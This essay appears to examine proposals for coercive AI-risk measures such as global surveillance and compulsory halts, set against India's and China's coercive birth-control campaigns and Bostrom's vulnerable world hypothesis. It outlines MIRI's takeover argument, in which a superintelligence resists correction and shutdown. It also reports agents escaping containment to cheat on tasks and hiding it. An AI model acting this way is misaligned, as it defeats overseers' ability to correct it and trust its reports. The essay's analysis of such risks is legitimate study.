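# Proposals for surveillance, force and extraordinary powers in AI risk writing

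## The AI risk argument and the questions to ask of a coercive remedy

Some researchers and writers who study AI believe that a sufficiently capable system could kill every human being. Some of them have proposed or examined drastic ways to prevent this, including global surveillance, one developer disabling all the others, airstrikes on data centers, sabotage between states and compulsory halts to research. Each would force people or states to act, or to stop acting, because of a forecast. In an earlier case, mainly from the late 1960s to the 1980s, governments forced or pressured people into birth control and justified it with forecasts of overpopulation. How similar the two cases are depends on what the AI forecast is, why those who accept it think persuasion will not be enough, and what they would do to whom.

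### Basic terms

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, though several large companies are trying to build one. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Alignment is separate from ability, since a system can give the right answers on an ethics test without acting on them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

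Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips or GPUs, linked together in data centers. Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. The usual measure of a training run's scale is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that sixteen H100s, a common high-end chip, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

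Chips are a practical means of enforcing a limit because they are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain and sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. Ideas are harder to track, and better algorithms reduce the hardware a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²³ two years later and need a ninth of the hardware. This is why a proposal to control chips can expand to cover research as well.

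### The argument for extinction

The organization most closely identified with the argument is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the short version, and the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives the long one. The argument has five steps.

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to beating any human player in three days. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and adding chips is easier than enlarging a brain. AI that can do AI research could also speed up its own improvement.
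2. A system able to carry out long, complicated projects will behave as if it had goals. This requires no feelings. The chess program Stockfish works around every obstacle an opponent puts up because those moves win games, and MIRI expects similar persistence from any AI that can see a project through in a changing world.
3. Nobody knows how to choose those goals reliably. Engineers do not write a modern model's behavior line by line. They run an automatic process that adjusts the weights, and they cannot read the result. Training may therefore leave a system pursuing something that merely accompanied good behavior during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to junk food.
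4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction and shutdown. Humans would be in the way, both because they use land, energy and materials and because they might build a rival system.
5. Humanity would lose the contest. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to about two centuries of work a week. It concedes that experiments and manufacturing would slow this down.

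MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in, while many other experts put it nearer 10 percent. The disagreement is about particular steps in the argument. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) accepts that the danger is possible but denies that they have shown it to be likely. Alignment may be easier than they think because engineers, unlike evolution, can pause training, test a model and change course, and can use existing AI systems to help. A misaligned system might also fail to take over if laboratories tightened their security and used other AI systems to watch it for signs of malice.

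Kraus's remaining doubt concerns what happens beforehand. The book's fictional takeover begins with a model able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in a world that has taken almost no precautions. AI has now proved the hypothesis. *Contra Scott on SURA*, by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026), contrasts this advance with the chatbots of 2024. The real world was more alert than the one in the story. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing, and by September the heads of the leading companies were publicly calling for a slowdown. The incident gives some support to the third step, on a small scale, while the reaction to it supports Kraus, at least as far as public alarm goes.

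### Why one developer is enough, and why promises may not hold

The argument applies even to careful and well-meaning builders. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence from "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" would kill everyone if its makers used anything like present techniques. MIRI therefore does not think people would be safe if the right country built it first.

If this is correct, a partial halt protects nobody for long. Cutting emissions at half of a region's factories makes the air somewhat cleaner, but if every AI developer except one stops, the last can still do all of the harm, only later. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer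 did. They conclude that a halt must cover all countries, which would include any whose governments do not believe the forecast.

In theory the companies could slow down whenever they liked, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

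Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. For example, protecting against the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. People who favor compulsion can fairly cite the episode as evidence that voluntary promises give way under pressure. But any government that tried to enforce the same thresholds by law would have the same problem with the tests.

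*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of the AI companies signed in July, says that every company and country has strong competitive reasons not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, the industry's proposals likewise depended on cooperation among rivals and, to some extent, on government. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do.

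The comparison may be slightly off, and the difference affects how much force is needed. Martin describes companies that will not slow down without assurance that their rivals will not take advantage. A company that would keep to a halt once it had that assurance needs inspections of its rivals more than the threat of punishment. And if MIRI is right, whoever wins the race dies with everyone else, so a developer who accepted the whole argument would have nothing to gain by cheating. A global halt would mainly have to force people who reject the argument or think they can manage the danger.

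Some people in the field still see promise in restraint by a single company. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes that a leading laboratory announce a halt to its work on new capabilities, on terms it sets itself. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume training if nobody followed. The company would lose some of its lead if the attempt failed, but success could start a general pause without coercion. Irving admits that a conditional promise would be difficult too, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

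Irving was answering the essayist Scott Alexander, who opposes the idea that worried employees should simply stop work and raise the alarm. In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. His fallback, by Vitalik's account, is for those companies to build as long a lead as they can and use it to work on safety. Vitalik objects that this is in practice the ordinary case for racing, in which each side believes it is the one to be trusted. Much of the appeal of a compulsory halt comes from distaste for that alternative.

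### Coercion and ordinary regulation

Coercion means making people or states comply by force, penalty or the threat of either. On that definition, any law backed by a penalty is coercive to some degree. Hobbes, Locke and Kant all thought that people needed a state with coercive powers to secure their rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, philosophers typically treat coercion as a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against an act but other reasons can outweigh it, and few believe that it is always unjustified. Garnett, in *Coercion*, argues that the word covers two overlapping concepts, a type of moral wrong and a type of moral bad. Under this distinction, a measure can be bad for the people subjected to it even if nobody does wrong by imposing it.

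Many people would defend medical licensing, nuclear inspections, quarantine and conscription, though the four differ in how coercive they are. A state that licenses doctors threatens penalties only against people who practice without a license, and anyone can avoid them by choosing other work. Nuclear inspections are more intrusive because inspectors enter a country's facilities, but they normally do so under a treaty that its government has accepted. A health officer may quarantine a traveler without her consent, even if she feels well and has broken no law, because she might infect others. The quarantine normally ends when a test or the passage of time shows that she is safe. Conscription can take years of a person's life or get them killed, and those who refuse face prison, though in a democracy an elected legislature has to approve it.

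Ordinary regulation sets conditions on an activity that people are free not to take up, and gives them some means of appeal. More strongly coercive measures compel people who have not agreed to them and cannot opt out. Rules on AI can be of either kind: a requirement to test a model before selling it resembles licensing, while seizing chips in a country that never joined an agreement is strongly coercive. Quarantine is probably the closest everyday comparison to the AI proposals, since it also restrains people because of harm they may cause later. The comparison is limited because doctors have usually seen the disease before, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

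### Six questions for each proposal

Because the label settles so little, the details of each measure have to carry the judgment.

- Whom does the measure coerce? It might be AI researchers, the owners of data centers, foreign governments or everyone alive. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict. Global surveillance would reach billions.
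- What does it do to them? An inspection, a fine, the loss of equipment and a bombing are all coercive, and a bombing can also kill people who had no part in the work.
- Who authorizes it? Aquinas reserved full coercive power for the whole people or a public authority, though he allowed the head of a household to inflict lesser punishments. Depending on the proposal, the decision could lie with a company, one government, a group of powerful states or an international body.
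- Do the people affected consent, either directly or through representatives they can remove? Vitalik describes one camp that expects superintelligence within about three years and another that expects something on the scale of the industrial revolution, with benefits that all of humanity should share. Members of the second camp would bear the costs of a halt for the sake of a danger they do not believe in.
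- What evidence supports the forecast? Mill allowed society to interfere with a person's liberty only for self-protection, never for that person's own good. A developer who risks everyone's life plainly falls within his rule, provided that the risk is real.
- Can anyone undo the measure if the forecast turns out to be wrong? A legislature can lift a ban, although years of lost medical research would not come back. Deaths are final, and a surveillance system may outlast the reason for building it. Those who fear superintelligence answer that extinction is irreversible too.

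Authors also differ in how far they advocate the measures they describe. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) openly argues that governments should prohibit the technology now, without waiting for another warning. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, though they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. They would enforce it first through diplomacy and sanctions and hold harsher means in reserve. In his work on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom mostly analyzes what policing civilization would need if some future technology made mass destruction easy. He describes a system of surveillance in detail without asking any government to build it.

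## Population forecasts and the coercion they were used to justify

After the Second World War, death rates fell quickly in much of Asia, Africa and Latin America while birth rates stayed high, and the world's population grew faster than ever before. Many scientists and officials expected food to run out. Some concluded that governments could no longer let parents decide how many children to have. India and China ran the two largest coercive programs that followed.

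### Ehrlich's forecast and proposals

The best-known forecast came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had made his name studying butterflies. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) wrote that humanity had already lost the battle to feed itself and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The world's population had taken about 80 years to grow from one billion to two billion, but by 1968 it was doubling about every 37 years, and the populations of poor countries were usually doubling every 20 to 35 years. A country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, housing, electricity and supply of doctors in that time just to maintain its standard of living. Ehrlich thought that most poor countries could not keep up, and that their death rates would rise unless birth rates fell.

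Ehrlich sketched three scenarios for roughly the next fifteen years. In one, fallout from Chinese nuclear weapons kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, nuclear war wipes out humanity. In the most optimistic, as many as half a billion people starve. Ehrlich told his readers that these were possibilities, not predictions, but he attached no such warning to the famine forecast on his first page. He was even less careful in interviews. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* quotes him telling CBS News in 1970 that "the end" would come within fifteen years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. Famine on the scale he forecast never came, partly because farmers learned to grow far more on the same land, as Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes.

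Ehrlich wanted the United States to limit births at home through incentives and penalties, and by compulsion if those failed. Abroad, he favored a form of triage, an idea he took from the writers William and Paul Paddock. The United States would send food only to countries that could become self-sufficient with its help, and none to those it judged beyond saving. The Paddocks thought India was probably one of these.

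Critics now most often quote Ehrlich's proposal on sterilization in India. An Indian official, S. Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilizing every Indian man with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments, and sent doctors to train people to perform vasectomies. "Coercion? Perhaps," he wrote, "but coercion in a good cause." He supported the plan even though he cited an estimate that a thousand surgeons would need eight years to operate on the men who already qualified, and thought it would be almost impossible to explain to Indians that sterilization was not castration.

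In his last chapter, Ehrlich addressed the possibility that he was wrong with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer loses little if there is no God. He argued that population control would save the world if his forecast was right, and would still leave people better fed, better housed and happier if it was wrong. He added that humanity could always grow again later if there was room. The wager leaves out the harm to the people coerced. A man sterilized by the state at thirty usually cannot have another child, even if the nation later wants more births.

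### Hardin's formula

In December 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons" in *Science*, which argued more carefully that persuasion would fail. He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought childbearing worked the same way wherever society shared the cost of raising children. He argued that appeals to conscience would make things worse in the long run, since the people who ignored them would leave more descendants.

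Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected." Taxation was one of his models. Few people enjoy paying taxes, but voters accept compulsory ones because a voluntary system would reward those who did not pay. Ehrlich's plan for India does not meet Hardin's condition, because American and Indian officials would have decided what happened to Indian fathers. But Hardin's formula also allows a majority to vote for a burden that falls mainly on other people, and it does not specify any legal protection for them.

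### India's Emergency

India tried to slow its population growth for more than twenty years before it turned to mass compulsion. *Factors explaining the dominion status of female sterilization in India* dates the country's national family planning program, the world's first, to 1952 and its shift toward permanent methods, mainly vasectomy, to 1966. The state had paid people to accept sterilization since 1959. *Contraceptive sterilisation*, a history of the practice in Australia, describes a doctor who learned to perform vasectomies in Bombay a few years before the Emergency and already spoke of "hookers" and of "snatching" people for the operation.

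On 25 June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency, which lasted until 21 March 1977. The government suspended civil liberties, jailed opponents and postponed the election due in 1976. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, became the driving force behind a greatly enlarged sterilization campaign.

The central government set yearly sterilization targets for the states, which divided them among districts and departments. Teachers and other public employees had to bring in a certain number of people and could lose pay if they failed. Both the people who accepted the operation and those who recruited them received rewards. According to Smithsonian magazine, many states required people to be sterilized before they could obtain water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or pay raises, and teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not complied.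 Police also rounded men up for surgery.

The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich’s Population Bomb* estimates that about 6 million men were sterilized in a single year. *Sterilization regret in India* puts the total for the Emergency, including women, at around 8 million people, most of them men and most of them forced. The poor suffered most, since a laborer's family might go hungry without a ration card, while a family with savings could still buy food. Officials with quotas to fill had an incentive to start with people who could not fight back, and lower-caste and Muslim communities suffered heavily.

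The sterilization campaign had the authority of a government elected in 1971, but the Emergency had removed the courts, newspapers and elections as ways to stop it. Officials did not seek the men's consent in any meaningful sense. A man who agreed to a vasectomy to keep his ration card was choosing between two harms that officials had imposed. Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and anger at the sterilizations was one of the main reasons.

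The government could cite two decades of disappointing results as evidence. *Sterilization incentives and associated regret among ever married women in India* reports that India's birth rate was about 41 per thousand in both 1951 and 1971. That was a reason to doubt the voluntary program, but it didn't show that only force would work. *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, a Commonweal magazine article from the time of the proposals, set conditions for compulsion, including that voluntary methods had been tried and had failed, and that the program would treat all castes and classes fairly and do more good than harm. It found no clear sign that India met these conditions. It also pointed out that stopping at two or three children made no sense for many millions of Indians, and that sterilizing them would not change the circumstances that made this so.

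The next government abandoned the campaign and renamed the effort "family welfare", but it could not restore most of the men's fertility. The Emergency also left a lasting distrust of vasectomy, which moved the burden of sterilization to women. Of more than 4 million sterilizations in India in 2014–15, only about 100,000 were on men. *Down But Not Out*, a review of vasectomy around the world, suggests that memories of the 1970s still keep demand low.

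### China's one-child policy

China began enforcing birth limits about a decade before the one-child policy, while Mao Zedong was still in power. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's contraception and menstrual cycles to catch unauthorized pregnancies early, and pressed the women to have abortions. The total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current rates, fell from nearly six in 1970 to about 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

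Mao's successors wanted to go further for economic reasons. According to Marketplace's (2010) summary of the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's account, Deng Xiaoping had inherited a very poor country and needed to raise living standards to secure his political legitimacy. By 1978 the leadership was considering a one-child limit but did not yet have a scientific case for it.

That case came from Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialized in cybernetics, the study of how to control complex systems. According to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), Song was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's former trusted science adviser, and Qian's backing helped him get an influential post. Song also had computers, which few Chinese demographers could use. While traveling abroad in the 1970s, he had come across *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of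 Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. In its computer models, economies and populations hit the earth's physical limits within a century if growth continued as before.

Song's group applied this way of thinking to China, which then had nearly a billion people. They estimated that the country could best support 700 million people or fewer about a hundred years later, then calculated which birth rates would bring the population down that far by about 2080. A population replaces itself at roughly 2.1 children per woman. At one child per woman, each generation is about half the size of the one before. Song's projections showed that only a rate closer to one than to two would reach the target in time.

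The main problem was the target, not the arithmetic in the second step. Nearly everything depended on the target, which rested on guesses about food, resources and technology a century ahead. A higher target would have allowed more children. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and convinced the leaders that his solution was the only way out. The prestige of defense science made his numbers hard for others to challenge. In an earlier article, Greenhalgh (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, disputing the common American view that it was simply the product of a repressive communist regime.

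Western demographers calculated soon afterward that a milder policy, a two-child limit with a minimum marriage age of 25, would have kept China’s population under 1.2 billion in 2000, the official goal at the time. Whyte (2015) concludes in *The True History of China’s Disastrous One-Child Policy* that China did not have to go from two children to one.

The Communist Party announced the policy nationally on 25 September 1980, in an open letter to members of the party and its youth league. Families who broke the limit paid fines and could lose their jobs. Officials could also refuse to register the child, who was then shut out of public schooling and health care. In 1983 the health system performed 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilizations and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices, and many of the patients had not freely agreed. From the late 1980s, an official who missed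 the local birth target could lose his chance of promotion or his post, even if he did well at everything else.

China's one-child policy had exceptions. From 1984 most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl, and the limit did not initially apply to ethnic minorities. Still, if everyone had obeyed the regulations of the late 1990s, close to two-thirds of the population would have had only one child. Women suffered most of the physical harm, since they underwent the abortions and most of the other procedures. Many families wanted a son, and sex-selective abortion and infanticide contributed to a shortage of girls that the Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* puts at 20 million.

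The Party's leaders authorized all this, and Chinese parents could not vote them out, so the one-child policy outlasted India's campaign by decades. The government ended it in 2015 and had raised the limit to three children by 2021, but birth rates have stayed low and the population is aging rapidly.

Chinese officials have long defended the one-child policy by saying that it prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai reject the figure. It comes from a study that fitted a straight line to birth rates from 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998 and counted the shortfall from that line as prevented births. The study's estimate was 338 million births prevented since 1970. Officials later raised the number and credited it to the policy, which began in 1980. In sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits, rates also fell well below the line. The argument is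 not settled. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, contends that comparisons with other countries can also depend on subjective choices, and that one such study understated the effect of compulsory birth limits. If he is right, coercion reduced births more than its critics allow, though that would not show that so much coercion was necessary.

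### How much Ehrlich had to do with it

Ehrlich's death in March 2026 revived the question of how much he was to blame. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, a December column for The Argument, Demsas (2026) objected to a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and omitted his support for coercive sterilization. She writes that the mass starvation he predicted never happened, but the policies he advocated were carried out. Others made stronger causal claims. The Washington Examiner traces India's program to his book, and the Breakthrough Institute credits him with inspiring China's one-child policy.

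India's population program was already sixteen years old when The Population Bomb came out, so the book did not start it. Ehrlich wrote that the Indian government had taken up the issue more than a decade before the American one. The Examiner credits Ehrlich with the plan to sterilize fathers of three, but he was backing an idea that an Indian official had already put forward. The book's title came from a pamphlet that the businessman Hugh Moore's foundation first issued in 1954 and that had since passed two million copies.

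The outsiders who encouraged India were mostly institutions with money and expertise. *60 Minutes Guest Supported Forced Sterilization for Indians*, by jjmilt, quotes a BBC account that mentions loans of tens of millions of dollars from the World Bank, the Swedish aid agency and the UN Population Fund. Robert McNamara, the head of the World Bank, praised India for "at long last" moving to deal with its population problem. In *Emergency! Emergency!*, which discusses the work of the historian Gyan Prakash, Gulati (2026) traces some of the groundwork for the campaign to demographers at Princeton.

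The case for Ehrlich's influence is stronger in American politics. His book sold about 3 million copies, and he spoke to television audiences of tens of millions. The Institute for Family Studies argues that President Nixon embraced birth control as foreign policy after Ehrlich's appeals, and that by 1976 the United States was denying food aid to countries that would not adopt such policies. But Congress had already tied economic aid to cooperation on population control in 1966, according to *The Population Control Holocaust* in The New Atlantis. Ehrlich probably made an existing policy more popular and easier to expand.

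Ehrlich's work may have influenced policy more directly in China. A Law & Liberty review of Greenhalgh's book on the one-child policy reports that Song Jian picked up *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth* in Helsinki and reused images and metaphors from both without attribution. Yet Greenhalgh's own articles describe the Club of Rome as the main influence, and China was forcing birth limits on its people before Song read either work. Its leaders wanted income per person to grow faster. Song's forecast helped them choose a more extreme measure and gave it scientific authority.

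Forecasts can also do harm that is hard to trace to one author. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that talk of a population "bomb" encouraged people to look for emergency solutions and to see parents as a danger to be disciplined rather than as possible allies in solving a shared problem. It names Ehrlich's book as one of the most influential examples.

Ehrlich denied responsibility for the abuses. According to Smithsonian magazine, he supported sterilization and American pressure on other governments but did not advocate the programs' brutality and discrimination. That distinction is partly fair, since he did not design the quotas or send the police. But he had called for the compulsory sterilization of millions of men, and he did not explain how a government could sterilize men who refused without using brutality.

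## Global surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in Global Policy in 2019, Bostrom asks what governments would have to do if some future invention that nobody can yet identify made it easy or tempting to wreck civilization. He answers that, for some inventions, states would need to watch everyone all the time. Unlike Ehrlich, who named the disaster he expected and said roughly when it would arrive, Bostrom doesn't predict a particular disaster or date.

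### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, gray ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Drawing one would be permanent, because people cannot un-invent things.

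Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", in which he asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

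Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing. Few would have listened without an explanation, but explaining would have spread the secret. Suppose that he and Albert Einstein then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities would close their physics departments, and some of the dismissed physicists would work out why and tell others. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

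The laws of physics rule this out, but nobody could have known that before doing the research. When Bostrom presented the idea at a TED conference in April 2019, his interviewer, Chris Anderson, objected that if nuclear explosions were so easy, the earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom replied, according to a transcript on the subtitling site Amara, that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks.

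### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that are extremely likely to devastate civilization, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
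- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. Fifteen percent is about 1.2 billion of the 8 billion people alive today, and as a share of population it is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu. Bostrom compares the economic threshold to the Great Depression, which cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly passed within a few years. He deliberately set the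 threshold for devastation below extinction because he wanted to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent occasional region-wide destruction.

Bostrom sorts civilizational vulnerabilities into four types. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nukes, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about. The more destructive an act is, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could spend that year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

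A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a reason to do enormous damage. In the Cold War, each superpower could hide enough missiles in submarines to retaliate after an attack, which reduced the temptation to attack first. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Each side might then strike because it feared that the other was about to.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. No single driver or farmer intends the warming or makes a noticeable difference to it.

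Type-0 covers accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield. Scientists at Los Alamos had earlier calculated whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in that one. In a pure Type-0 case, the people in charge are willing to go ahead even without pressure from a rival, because they sincerely believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

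### Why Bostrom rejects the milder remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. People could stop developing technology, change what people want, police individuals far better, or govern states far better. He wants a general solution that would work against nearly any black ball.

Bostrom rejects stopping technological development altogether. He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so nearly all inventive activity worldwide would have to cease, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more favorable to selective restraint. Scientists could avoid work on laser isotope separation, which might let smaller plants enrich uranium, and put more effort into protective work such as monitoring disease outbreaks. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if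 attack remains easier than defense.

Bostrom estimates that even if governments somehow halved the apocalyptic residual by changing people's motives, Type-1 risk would fall by only 5 or 10 percent. This is because nobody knows how many destructive people a new technology would require, and the number might be anywhere from one to many thousands. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three factors of ten, halving the residual eliminates about a tenth of the possibilities (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.1). If the range spans six factors of ten, halving the residual eliminates about a twentieth.

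Changing people's motives would do little better against Type-2b vulnerabilities. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would tempt that many people. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2 percent, this would prevent the devastation only if the actual saving fell between those two figures. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, because friendlier attitudes among a few powerful states could help a great deal.

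Narrower countermeasures have gaps as well. Other scientists can rediscover an idea that is kept secret. Controls on materials work for uranium but would not work for a material as common as glass. Punishment does not deter people willing to die, and one developer's caution achieves little if reckless developers follow.

This leaves strong global governance and preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop a destructive act before it happens. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 popular version of the argument, Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with one decision-making entity. They say this could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful single state or a very robust system of cooperation, and do not choose among the three.

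Policing mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, and governance addresses Type-2a. Some cases need both. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom would treat that country as delinquent, much like a failed state, even if it had refused surveillance because its constitution protected privacy. Neither remedy would do much to prevent a true Type-0 accident, since a well-policed and well-governed world could still agree to run the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that the two together would handle most vulnerabilities.

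### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what intensive policing could look like with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after an 18th-century prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who continue the activity after repeated warnings face arrest or another penalty. The tag may come off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own.

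The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized clip, and it goes to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

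China's birth planning workers did something similar on a smaller scale when they kept records of women's menstrual cycles. They were looking for one kind of event in one group of people, while the freedom tag would record everything that everyone did.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no penalty would deter, though he offers no data for this figure. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them could destroy a city, there would be far more attackers than cities of a million people. If each could destroy the world, police who caught 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight, any one of whom could destroy it. Bostrom therefore wants the surveillance system to be extremely reliable.

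Less complete measures could also be harsh. Bostrom expects that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. At that ratio, catching all 8,000 plotters would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people. A partial Panopticon might avoid this by requiring tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern".

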